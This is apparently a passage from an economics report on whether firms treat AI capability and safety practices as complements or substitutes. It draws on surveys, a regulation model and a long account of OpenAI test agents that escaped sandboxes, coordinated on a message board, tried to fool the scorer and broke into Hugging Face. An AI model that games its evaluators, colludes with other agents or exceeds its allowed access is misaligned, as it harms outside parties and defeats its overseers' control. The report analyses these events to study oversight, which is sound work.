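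A larger EY survey followed in December. It covered 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). The table compares the two EY surveys with the one Pogorelec describes, which the research company Vanson Bourne conducted among companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Who answered | What their AI does | How they control it |
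|---|---|---|
| 202 decision-makers at large American companies | 91% are piloting or deploying agents | 98% have a formal policy, but 26% can't detect unauthorised agents |
| 1,754 business and government leaders | 41% let agents make or approve material decisions | 6% can monitor, detect problems and recover across most or all agents |
| 3,600 managers at large companies | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, say it can act without routine review | 87% say they need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI |

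Nearly every company in the September survey had a policy, but 47% of respondents told EY that their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. Gonzalez (2026) reports the same figure in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*. If both findings refer to all 202 companies, at least 45% had a policy and had bypassed governance.

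Economists and lawyers would suspect paper compliance, where a firm has a policy or committee that doesn't change what it deploys or how. The September figures give some support for this. Roughly half of the companies with agents had not updated their governance to cover them, and a policy written for chatbots may not cover which accounts an agent can reach. But a company that skipped one review in a hundred would give the same answer about bypassing as one that skipped most of them. The sample is also small enough that the 47% could easily be off by 7 percentage points in either direction, even if EY had chosen the companies at random.

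The survey can't show whether having a policy makes a difference, because only about four of the 202 companies lacked one. The percentages also don't show whether the 36% of companies that had suffered a harmful AI incident were the ones that had bypassed their governance.

Neely reports that among companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and that the reviews went on to change decisions about deployment. This suggests that governance changes decisions when companies actually use it. The 92% probably overstates what a review of a typical system would find, since companies tend to review their riskiest projects and a reviewer can nearly always find something to improve. EY also sells such reviews.

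The statistic doesn't show what the changed decisions were, so it combines reviews that increased adoption with reviews that reduced it. If a bank's reviewers find a fault in its agent and the engineers fix it, the bank may then give the agent more power, and the review has worked as a complement. If the reviewers cancel the project, the review has reduced adoption, perhaps rightly.

The December survey comes closest to providing the data needed to test complementarity, because it covers agents' authority as well as controls. In it, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material decisions and 6% had full controls, so at least 35% gave agents that authority without full controls. If authority and full controls were unrelated, about 2.5% of organisations would have both. A share well above that would be evidence of joint adoption, and the evidence would be stronger if it came from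 comparing organisations of similar size and industry.

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) links controls with financial results. The theory predicts this link if controls make agents more valuable. But only 6% of the sample, about 105 organisations, had built such thorough controls, and they are probably richer and better managed than the rest. They may also run more agents, which would give them larger savings with or without the controls. An organisation that has spent heavily on controls also has a reason to report that the money was well spent.

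In a survey by Grant Thornton, another accounting and consulting firm, only 7% of organisations still piloting AI felt very confident of passing an independent governance audit within 90 days, compared with 74% of those with fully integrated AI. Grant Thornton says that organisations with stronger governance adopt AI faster, but it could equally be that governance matures as organisations gain experience of AI. Organisations that feel confident may also fail an audit. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that only one in five organisations in the survey had tested a plan for responding to AI failures.

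According to Cybersecurity Dive, an older EY survey of nearly 1,000 senior executives found that companies with defined principles for responsible AI experienced 30% fewer risks. The principles may prevent problems, or cautious companies may be more likely both to write principles and to use AI for less dangerous work. To tell which explanation is right, EY would have to compare companies that use AI for similar work.

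### How the wording changes the answer

Managers at similar companies can look reckless or careful depending on the choices a survey offers them. In EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. In the survey Pogorelec describes, 45% of respondents ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible.

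The word "exhaustive" probably explains much of the difference. Few firms vet anything exhaustively, because the last test takes as much work as the first and finds fewer problems. A manager who stops after a sensible amount of testing would count among the 85%. In the technology poll, 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight, a more specific figure that is harder to attribute to wording.

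Estimates of how much authority companies give AI also vary. Insurance Business reports that 95% of organisations don't let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review, while EconoTimes reports that 41% let agents make or approve material decisions. The two surveys may be describing much the same practice, since a refund of a few thousand pounds might be material without being high-stakes, and an agent could approve it subject to a person's review.

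Survey percentages are especially high when the question is whether something has ever happened. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. If each company had 30 AI projects, and each project had an independent 10% chance of being slowed by governance, about 96% of companies would have at least one slowed project, even though 90% of projects were not delayed.

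Managers who say that governance gets in the way may be objecting to how their company does it. Pogorelec reports that 87% of managers want faster authorisation for AI projects, and that 91% of those also want more effective approval and control. About 79% of all the managers therefore want both, which makes sense if their current system is slow and misses problems. A committee that meets once a month may delay a harmless chatbot for weeks and then approve a dangerous agent after reading a two-page summary. Such a committee would be a substitute for capability adoption, while automatic tests that found more problems in less time could be a complement.

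### Inside the teams

Surveys of executives show little about what happens to a control after someone approves it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 of people who work on AI in industry. Most of the studies used interviews, and they cover both AI developers and companies that use AI in other products.

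Before about 2023, responsible AI work was mostly improvised. Individual enthusiasts started it, often after a public scandal, and some developers discovered bias in their systems only by chance. In one study, practitioners said their organisations had told them to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, instead of looking for harmful bias. More recent studies describe specialised jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and internal databases of failures reported by users. At some companies, managers now consider good documentation when they judge an employee's performance.

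That last change should help where launch bonuses draw effort away from safety work, but employees may then write documents instead of making models safer. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners fear documentation will become a compliance exercise that nobody learns from. The researchers also report that teams struggle to keep documents up to date as models change, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for them.

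Practitioners still lack training for the new roles and tools, and many of the tools don't fit the particular product or stage of work. In a few of the studies, which covered finance, human resources and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the expertise to do it.

Those organisations come closest to paper compliance as defined here, but a shortage of specialists could have produced the same result. Suppose a bank requires a bias test for every new model and employs one person who can run it. When three models are due in the same week, that person won't have time to test them all. An auditor would find that the bank often ignores its policy, but the bank may want the tests and be unable to find people to run them.

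The review is much better evidence of how practices work than of how common they are. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to discuss responsible AI with a researcher probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Some of the apparent progress could also come from researchers interviewing more specialists as specialist jobs became more common. One study avoids this second problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They also described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, though that doesn't necessarily mean their firms would stop a launch over an ethical problem.

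### Delay, paper compliance or crowding out

The gap between firms' adoption of AI and their adoption of controls could have three explanations. Firms may adopt both, but with a delay, as Stolyarov and Jovanovic's work on complementary technologies would suggest. They may have adopted policies that have no effect. Or deadlines and tight budgets may be crowding out controls that firms value. Each explanation predicts a different pattern when researchers observe the same firm more than once.

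| Explanation | The firm's controls a year later | What its AI may do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Working controls have caught up | Little, until the controls are ready |
| Paper compliance | More policies, but the same tests, logs and deployments | More, whatever the policy says |
| Crowding out | Fewer or weaker controls while the pressure lasts, then a recovery | More, as the controls weaken |

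Delay fits the British figures best, because 38% of firms using or considering AI planned to introduce security practices within a year. But planning takes little commitment, and nobody knows how many of these firms followed through. Delay alone does not explain the 31% with no plans. Some of them may use AI for so little that special controls aren't worth introducing, which could be true even if AI and controls are complements.

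Repeating the survey wouldn't settle the matter unless DSIT followed the same firms, because new AI users change the share of firms with security practices. Suppose 100 firms use AI and 24 of them have security practices. Over the next year, 20 more of those firms introduce some, while another 100 firms start using AI without any. The share with practices falls from 24% to 22% (44 of 200). It would look as if firms were cutting back on safety, although none had and 20 had added practices.

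In DSIT's survey, the share of small businesses that assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41% between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 editions, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%. AI adoption may have diverted time and money from security, but these falls mostly returned small businesses to their level of two years earlier, and the smallest businesses strengthened some of their controls over the same period. DSIT first asked about AI in 2025/2026, so nobody can check whether the small businesses that cut back were the ones that had adopted AI.

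At large companies, crowding out seems more plausible, and time is probably a tighter limit than money. The companies in EY's September survey said they had bypassed governance to meet deadlines, and reviews changed decisions when the companies carried them out. In the survey that Pogorelec describes, 47% of managers named security, governance and compliance as an area of heavy AI investment, more than named any other area. A company can spend that money on monitoring software and still skip a two-week review before a launch. However, a company that complies only on paper would also skip reviews. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether the same company carries out its reviews when no deadline is near.

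## What frontier AI developers have done under pressure

The theory predicts the most crowding out at frontier developers because they have close rivals, their safety and capability teams compete for the same researchers and chips, and people outside the firm would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. But frontier developers also employ many of the people who know how to test and monitor AI, so they have less excuse than a bank for omitting controls.

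An outsider can look for several signs that a developer is cutting back on safety to move faster, but each could also have a more innocent cause.

| What outsiders can observe | What would suggest crowding out | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for testing | Less time for stronger models | Automatic tests do more in a day |
| Safety reports | Reports that appear after the release, or never | The release was a minor update |
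| Staff and computing for safety | A falling share of the total | Safety work has moved into other teams |
| Outside evaluation | Less time or access for evaluators | Legal limits on sharing information |
| Published safety framework | Looser rules when a rival is about to release | The old rules cost a lot and prevented little |

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it requires before going further. Its exceptions can matter as much as its rules. For example, a developer might promise to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, unless a rival releases a similar model without them. If every developer made this promise, they could all wait for one another, but a release by the least careful one would permit the rest to release their models without the safeguards too.

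The evidence on OpenAI is unusually detailed because the company, outside researchers and the state of California have published accounts of what went wrong when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and weren't supposed to reach the internet or talk to one another. They found ways to do both, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face says the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks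 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and to a user of another service.

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many agents recognised that what they were doing was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

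The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their methods and were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online, but agrees that concern about the scorer kept them going. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer didn't check methods, so the agents gained nothing.

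The agents behaved like the product team with too large a launch bonus. OpenAI could measure whether an agent had completed a task more easily than whether it had stayed within bounds, and training had sometimes rewarded agents that went out of bounds. Some tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping when a task can't be done, and to judge how they did the work as well as whether they finished it.

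The test was itself a safety practice. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and a count of its safety practices would have included this one in its favour. But the test's thoroughness added to the danger. OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. Thorough testing and monitoring are therefore complements here, because a developer gains more from monitoring when it pushes a capable model harder in a test.

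### Why nobody was watching

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, but they didn't cover the tests in which the break-in happened. They did cover many of the company's training runs and most of its own use of coding agents. For its customers, OpenAI uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, instructs agents to stay within bounds, and runs an "auto-review" system in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect.

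OpenAI carried out both activities in the same month, with the same managers, rivals and available technology, so none of these factors can explain why it protected its products better than its tests.

Auto-review probably complements capability, because a customer who can rely on a second model to catch dangerous actions has less need to approve each step personally and can give the agent more to do. OpenAI recommends it to customers for its coding agent, and has good reason to, since an agent that deletes a customer's files loses OpenAI sales. In the tests, by contrast, much of the damage fell on Hugging Face, and OpenAI says that its own customers' data and services were unaffected. The monitoring of coding agents and training runs also fits this explanation, because a misbehaving coding agent can damage OpenAI's own systems and cheating in training can spoil a product.

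But other explanations fit as well. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company turns off the classifiers in these tests because it wants to know the most a model can do. That is a good reason to turn off a safeguard that blocks the model, but a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts somebody. OpenAI also believed that the sandbox was secure. In Choi's model, a firm that has limited the damage from a break-in has less reason to pay for monitoring, and OpenAI may have reasoned the same way but trusted the sandbox too much. Or the company may have extended its monitors to the most obvious places first and not reached these tests yet.

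Monitoring would probably have helped, though perhaps less than OpenAI's figures suggest. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, an advantage that monitors running in July would have lacked. OpenAI also found that its usual instructions and software for customers can cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. It measured this on a test it designed after the break-in, and calls the experiments preliminary in its technical report.

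The gap between products and tests makes it harder to rate companies' safety practices. A rater who gave credit for monitoring a model's reasoning would have been right to give it to OpenAI in June, because the monitors existed and covered much of its work. To find the gap, the rater would have had to ask which activities had no monitor and how dangerous they were. Published policies rarely include that detail, and companies have little reason to volunteer it.

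### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff and security tools noticed parts of the problem well before the break-in. The table follows OpenAI's own account.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was |
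| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | Staff took the service offline, fixed the flaws they had found and restarted testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

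The advice on June 27 looks most like a choice of speed over safety, because the staff knew about the agents' activity and let the test continue. But OpenAI's account doesn't include their reasons. They may have wanted to avoid a delay, or they may have thought the agents were still safely contained. A company needs different remedies for pressure and for a wrong estimate of the danger, because relaxing a deadline won't help staff who don't believe there is a danger.

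The problem in May was poor communication. A team had seen the message board, but six weeks later the people in charge of the response didn't understand what it meant. Companies lose information this way even without pressure from rivals, though people in a hurry probably lose more of it.

Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible for the break-in until a week later. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer.

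### What changed afterwards

In response, OpenAI paused some trial-and-error training on the models it planned to release next, moved staff to security and safety, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. At the end of August, it said this work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

Slowing research to improve safety doesn't show that a company treats the two as substitutes, because a shortage of staff would have the same effect. Suppose a bad accident teaches the earlier firm with four teams that safety is worth more than it thought, so that b rises from 1 to 2. The firm then moves from 2.33 teams on AI and 1.67 on safety to two on each, although the two are complements. A firm that could hire freely would instead raise both to 4 units. OpenAI moved existing staff, which suggests that it was short of specialists,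 at least over a few weeks. The accident may also have lowered the value of continuing research that OpenAI could no longer be sure of containing.

The cost of the pause also suggests that OpenAI had spent too little on monitoring, even by its own standards. If more monitoring would have prevented the break-in, it would have saved the company weeks of delay, an investigation and a lawsuit. Some of the factories that cut safety when they were short of cash seem to have made the same mistake.

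Two of the new rules are specific enough for an outsider to follow up:

- OpenAI now requires its monitors to cover all training and testing in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. For its Astra models, which were still unreleased in August, the rule extends to every use of the model with tools.
- When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

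OpenAI's monitoring rule requires more monitoring as models become more capable, so the company is using more of its computing power for monitors. It is thus adopting capability and safety practices together, but one company's rule, adopted after an embarrassing accident, is poor evidence that monitoring earns back what a company spends on it.

On June 27, the test went on because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule, work stops after a severe alert unless staff clear the alert in time. The rule will also interrupt a lot of harmless work. Suppose that 90 of every 100 severe alerts are false and that staff can clear 60 of the false ones in time. They then have to stop work 40 times, 30 of them unnecessarily. Researchers close to a deadline will resent the unnecessary stops, so the rule will be hardest to follow when a rival is about to release a model.

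OpenAI also promises to slow its capability work "when needed" to keep safeguards ahead of the risks. Outsiders can't check this promise in the same way, because OpenAI decides when slowing down is needed.

### What the outside investigation could and could not find

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21, a day after discovering the link, and promised a technical report. It then gave METR and Redwood more than 1,000 complete transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment from OpenAI, call the exercise an excellent precedent. It is good evidence that a developer under pressure may still allow outside scrutiny.

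However, they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and mostly studied the week from July 7 to July 13. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note a removal.

The independent report's scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. So the report provides strong evidence about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but almost none about why OpenAI's managers had left the tests without monitors. To judge whether competition contributed to the lack of monitors, readers have to rely on accounts from OpenAI or its opponents.

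METR has since called for deeper investigations, in which outside researchers should be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. Interviews would be the most useful of these for understanding incentives, if researchers could ask who decided what to monitor and what the alternatives would have cost.

Outside evaluation of this kind requires an invitation from the company. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back, and a company that refuses access may look as if it is hiding something. These pressures are not necessarily decisive, but both are weaker if access is routine.

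### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it watched them. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. If the state proves that, OpenAI would be an example of paper compliance at a company with plenty of expertise.

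OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that the company took misalignment seriously (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If every lab has this problem, it may be technically hard to solve, or the labs may all be cutting the same corners, as race models predict.

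California and OpenAI also disagree about how OpenAI found out. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In its August reports, OpenAI says that its security tool alerted it on July 19 and that it then told Hugging Face. A court may well want to settle this, because a company that finds its own accidents has better monitoring than one that hears about them from the victim.

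According to California, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Losing control is not defined, so the count could include both an agent opening a forbidden web page and the break-in itself. It is also hard to tell whether 80 is a lot, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone. The gap between 80 and 27 is more informative, because it suggests that the incidents a developer chooses to publish are not a reliable measure of its safety.

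California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's inquiry by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. A company facing a lawsuit has reason to share as little as possible, whatever it thinks about safety.

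So far these are allegations. OpenAI is known to have left the monitors off and kept the tests going, but it could have done so because it put growth first or because it misjudged its sandbox. Internal messages could help determine which. If they showed that a manager rejected a proposal to monitor these tests because it would take computing power from a training run, that would be direct evidence that capability work crowded out safety work.

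The suit could also make OpenAI bear more of the harm itself, though probably not through fines alone. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for such a company. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and stop the practices behind them, and either could cost far more.

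### A reorganisation before the stock market listing

In August, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, the Financial Times reported that the company had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The two accounts seem to describe much the same arrangement, in which senior people in existing teams are responsible for each danger.

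In theory, spreading safety work across other teams could help or hurt. It is risky by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning about bonuses. But safety staff who work inside other teams may hear of problems sooner, and OpenAI's trouble in May and June was partly that people who saw the warning signs didn't pass them on to the people who could act. Which team safety staff belong to matters less than how many people do the work, how much computing power they get and whether they can stop a release.

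*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, head of ethics and chief futurist announced their departures in the same week. Its former chief operating officer did too, and its chief revenue officer was also leaving, so the departures are harder to read as a retreat from safety in particular. Axios's source says that co-founder Greg Brockman wanted a leadership team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

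Competition for business customers could well improve the safeguards in OpenAI's products. A bank choosing between two suppliers will care whether an agent leaks its data, and will probably ask for evidence. It has much less reason to ask how the supplier contains unreleased models during a test, so competition may do little to improve the kind of practice that failed in July.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

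On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no more detail.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also gives the researchers' side. Korbak said that talking to METR, a group OpenAI itself had brought in, was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. It also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to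 let outside safety monitors into the company. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term business interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither side has published what the researchers shared. Any AI developer has good reason to protect some secrets, including security flaws that an attacker could use. OpenAI also had a legal reason for caution. California had subpoenaed it on September 30, nine days before it confirmed the firings, and companies under investigation usually try to control what their staff tell outsiders. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to reduce scrutiny.

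How OpenAI treats other employees would be better evidence than either side's statement. If it also fires people who share similarly sensitive information for commercial reasons, it is probably enforcing a rule about information. The researchers' account becomes more likely if OpenAI tolerates such sharing, or if it punishes people who raise safety concerns only inside the company.

The firings could reduce safety work even if they were justified. In the earlier model of a product team, k is the value the team puts on its first unit of safety work. With a launch bonus of 4 and k at 6, the team did 2 units each of safety and launch work. If its members come to think that safety work could get them fired, and k falls to 5, they do 1 unit of safety work and 3 of launch work, without any change in policy or budget. The three researchers said they feared the firings would make colleagues less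 willing to disagree openly. Work that involves outsiders, such as helping an evaluator or agreeing on common standards with rivals, is most at risk because anyone doing it has to decide what to share.

### Why a handful of companies cannot settle the question

Even complete information about OpenAI would describe only one company. Only a few companies build the most capable models, too few for the statistical tests described earlier. Suppose there were five, and all five shortened their testing after a rival's release. If each had been equally likely to lengthen or shorten it, the chance of all five shortening it would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. Even a unanimous result would only just count as significant, and only if the companies decided independently. But they watch one another, hire one another's staff and respond to the same news.

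They also change many things at once. Between July and October, OpenAI suffered the break-in, paused training, rebuilt its security, expanded its monitoring, lost several senior people, reorganised its safety work, prepared for a stock market listing and came under state investigation. If its safety spending rose over those months, nobody could say which of these caused the increase.

A study inside one company could do better, because a developer makes far more decisions about alerts than about frameworks. For every serious alert, a researcher could record whether staff stopped the activity, how long they took, and how close the next release was. OpenAI's 80 or so incidents might already be enough to find a large effect. Suppose half of them happened in the month before a release, and staff stopped the activity in 40% of those cases but in 70% of the others. A gap that large would arise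 by chance less than 1% of the time. It could still be there because the incidents just before a release were less serious, so the researcher would also need to know what the agents had done.

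## What regulation does to both choices

A government that wants firms to take more care with AI can require safety practices, pay for them, or charge firms for the harm they cause. Each policy also changes firms' use of AI, and the direction of that change often depends on whether safety and capability are complements or substitutes.

### The cost of a legal minimum

In the quadratic example with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the firm chooses 3.33 units of AI and 2.67 of safety, and earns a profit of 4.67. If a new law requires 4 units of safety, the firm's best amount of AI is still a + cy, so its AI use rises from 3.33 to 4.00, but its profit falls from 4.67 to 4.00.

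A mandate therefore still lowers the firm's profit, even when safety and AI adoption are complements. The extra safety makes AI more valuable to the firm, but by less than it costs, or the firm would have bought it without the law. Requiring 3 units, slightly more than the firm would choose, would lower profit by only 0.04, but the loss grows with the square of the distance from the firm's own choice.

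The law may also lead some firms not to use AI at all. Without AI, the firm would choose 1 unit of safety and earn 0.50. Using AI adds 4.17 to its profit before the law and 3.50 after it, if the law covers only firms that use AI. Suppose adopting AI also has a fixed cost that differs between firms. A firm with a fixed cost of 4 would adopt AI without the law but not with it.

Among 1,000 such firms, with fixed costs spread evenly from 0 to 5, the law would cut the number of AI users from 833 to 700. Each remaining user would go from 3.33 units to 4.00, so total AI use would barely change. Adoption would therefore fall by a sixth if measured by the number of users, but rise by a fifth if measured by how much AI each user uses.

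A strict enough law makes even a firm with no fixed cost give up AI. As the legal minimum rises to 6 units, this firm's AI use rises to 5. Above 6, the firm is better off without AI.

If the law instead made every firm pay for the 4 units of safety, whether or not it used AI, firms could no longer avoid the cost by giving up AI. All 1,000 would then adopt it, and all would earn less than before the law.

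When AI and safety are substitutes (c = −0.5), the firm chooses 2 units of AI and no safety, and earns 2.00. Requiring 1 unit of safety cuts its AI use to 1.50 and its profit to 1.63.

### When compulsion is the right tool

If a firm would gain from more safety, the government should first ask why the firm hasn't bought it. Perhaps its managers think the first unit of safety is worth 0.5 (c = 0.5) when it is worth 1. They would then choose 3 units of AI and 2 of safety, and the firm would earn 4.50 instead of 4.67. A legal minimum of 2.67 units of safety would help the firm, but so would good information about what accidents cost.

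Or the firm may lack money, like the earlier one with four teams to divide between AI and safety. It chooses 2.33 units of AI and 1.67 of safety, and earns 4.17. If a loan let it hire two more teams, it would do more of both and earn 4.67. If the law instead required 2.67 units of safety, the firm would have to move one team from AI to safety, and its profit would fall to 2.67. A loan won't help, though, if there are no specialists to hire.

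Requiring safety practices makes more sense when the harm falls on people outside the firm. Suppose each unit of AI does 1 unit of harm to outsiders if the firm has no safety practices, and each unit of safety reduces that harm by 0.2. At the firm with c = 0.5, requiring 4 units of safety cuts total harm from 1.56 to 0.80. Outsiders gain 0.76 and the firm loses 0.67, so the law produces a small net gain of 0.09.

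If each unit of safety removed only a twentieth of the harm, the same law would raise total harm from 2.89 to 3.20, because the firm would use more AI. Because of this effect, called risk compensation, a regulator needs to know how well a practice works before requiring it.

### Comparing the instruments

The table applies four policies to the firm with a = 2 and b = 1. Each cell gives AI use, safety and harm to outsiders, again assuming each unit of safety removes a fifth of the harm. The last column has c = 0.5 and four teams.

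| Policy | Complements | Substitutes | Complements, total fixed at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33, 2.67, 1.56 | 2.00, 0, 2.00 | 2.33, 1.67, 1.56 |
| Legal minimum of 4, 1 or 2.67 units of safety | 4.00, 4.00, 0.80 | 1.50, 1.00, 1.20 | 1.33, 2.67, 0.62 |
| Subsidy of 0.5 per unit of safety | 3.67, 3.33, 1.22 | 1.67, 0.67, 1.44 | 2.17, 1.83, 1.37 |
| Liability for all harm | 3.33, 3.33, 1.11 | 0.77, 0.77, 0.65 | 2.00, 2.00, 1.20 |
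| AI use capped a quarter below its old level | 2.50, 2.25, 1.38 | 1.50, 0.25, 1.43 | 1.75, 1.88, 1.09 |

The sizes of these effects depend on how strict each policy is, so their directions are more informative. A safety minimum and a safety subsidy each raise AI use only when safety and AI are complements and the firm can expand. If the firm is limited to four teams, every unit of safety uses capacity that would otherwise go to AI.

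Liability makes the firm pay for a larger share of the harm each unit of AI does, but it also makes safety more valuable to the firm. In the first column, these two effects on AI use happen to cancel. In the second column, liability weakens the conflict between AI and safety, moving c from −0.5 to −0.3, and the firm buys some safety, whereas it bought none without liability.

A cap on capability can reduce safety practices. When capability and safety are complements, the capped firm has less AI to protect, so it cuts safety from 2.67 to 2.25, although total harm still falls. At the firm short of staff, the cap frees engineers, and some of them move to safety.

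The effect of disclosure and audits depends on what other people do with the information. Customers will reward a firm for tests that protect them, but publishing the results of tests of a model's weapons knowledge helps only if a regulator, a court or a worried employee acts on those results.

Insurance works like liability if the insurer can check the firm's controls. It suits frequent, moderate losses, such as misdirected payments, because the insurer can price them from experience. An insurer with no record of AI catastrophes can't price them well and will probably limit its cover.

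Several of these policies fail when firms comply only on paper. A firm can meet a mandate for written policies without changing its systems, or collect a subsidy for monitoring software whose output nobody reads. Its disclosures are then misleading, and an insurer that relies on a questionnaire charges it the wrong premium. Audits and surprise visits help if inspectors test the controls directly, as the randomised workplace inspections suggest.

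Liability rules are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, because the firm pays for actual damage. Liability fails when victims can't trace the harm to the firm, or when the damage exceeds what the firm owns. A cap on capability or use also works without good paperwork, provided somebody can measure what is capped. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development. That seems more plausible for limits on computing power, which needs large data centres, than for limits on what a bank lets its AI agent do.

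Mandates and subsidies are the most vulnerable to risk compensation, where firms respond to better safety by using more AI, because neither makes firms pay for the additional use. Liability does make them pay, and a cap on AI use prevents them from going beyond a set limit. A regulator worried about risk compensation could combine a minimum safety standard with liability, so that a firm that meets the standard still pays for any remaining harm.

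Safety work required by regulation can also crowd out other safety work. Suppose a bank has two specialists who spend all their time trying to trick its AI agent. If a new law requires detailed documentation and the bank can't hire anyone else, one of them may have to stop testing to write reports. The bank's measured compliance would then rise even though its agent had become less safe.

### How managers react to news of regulation

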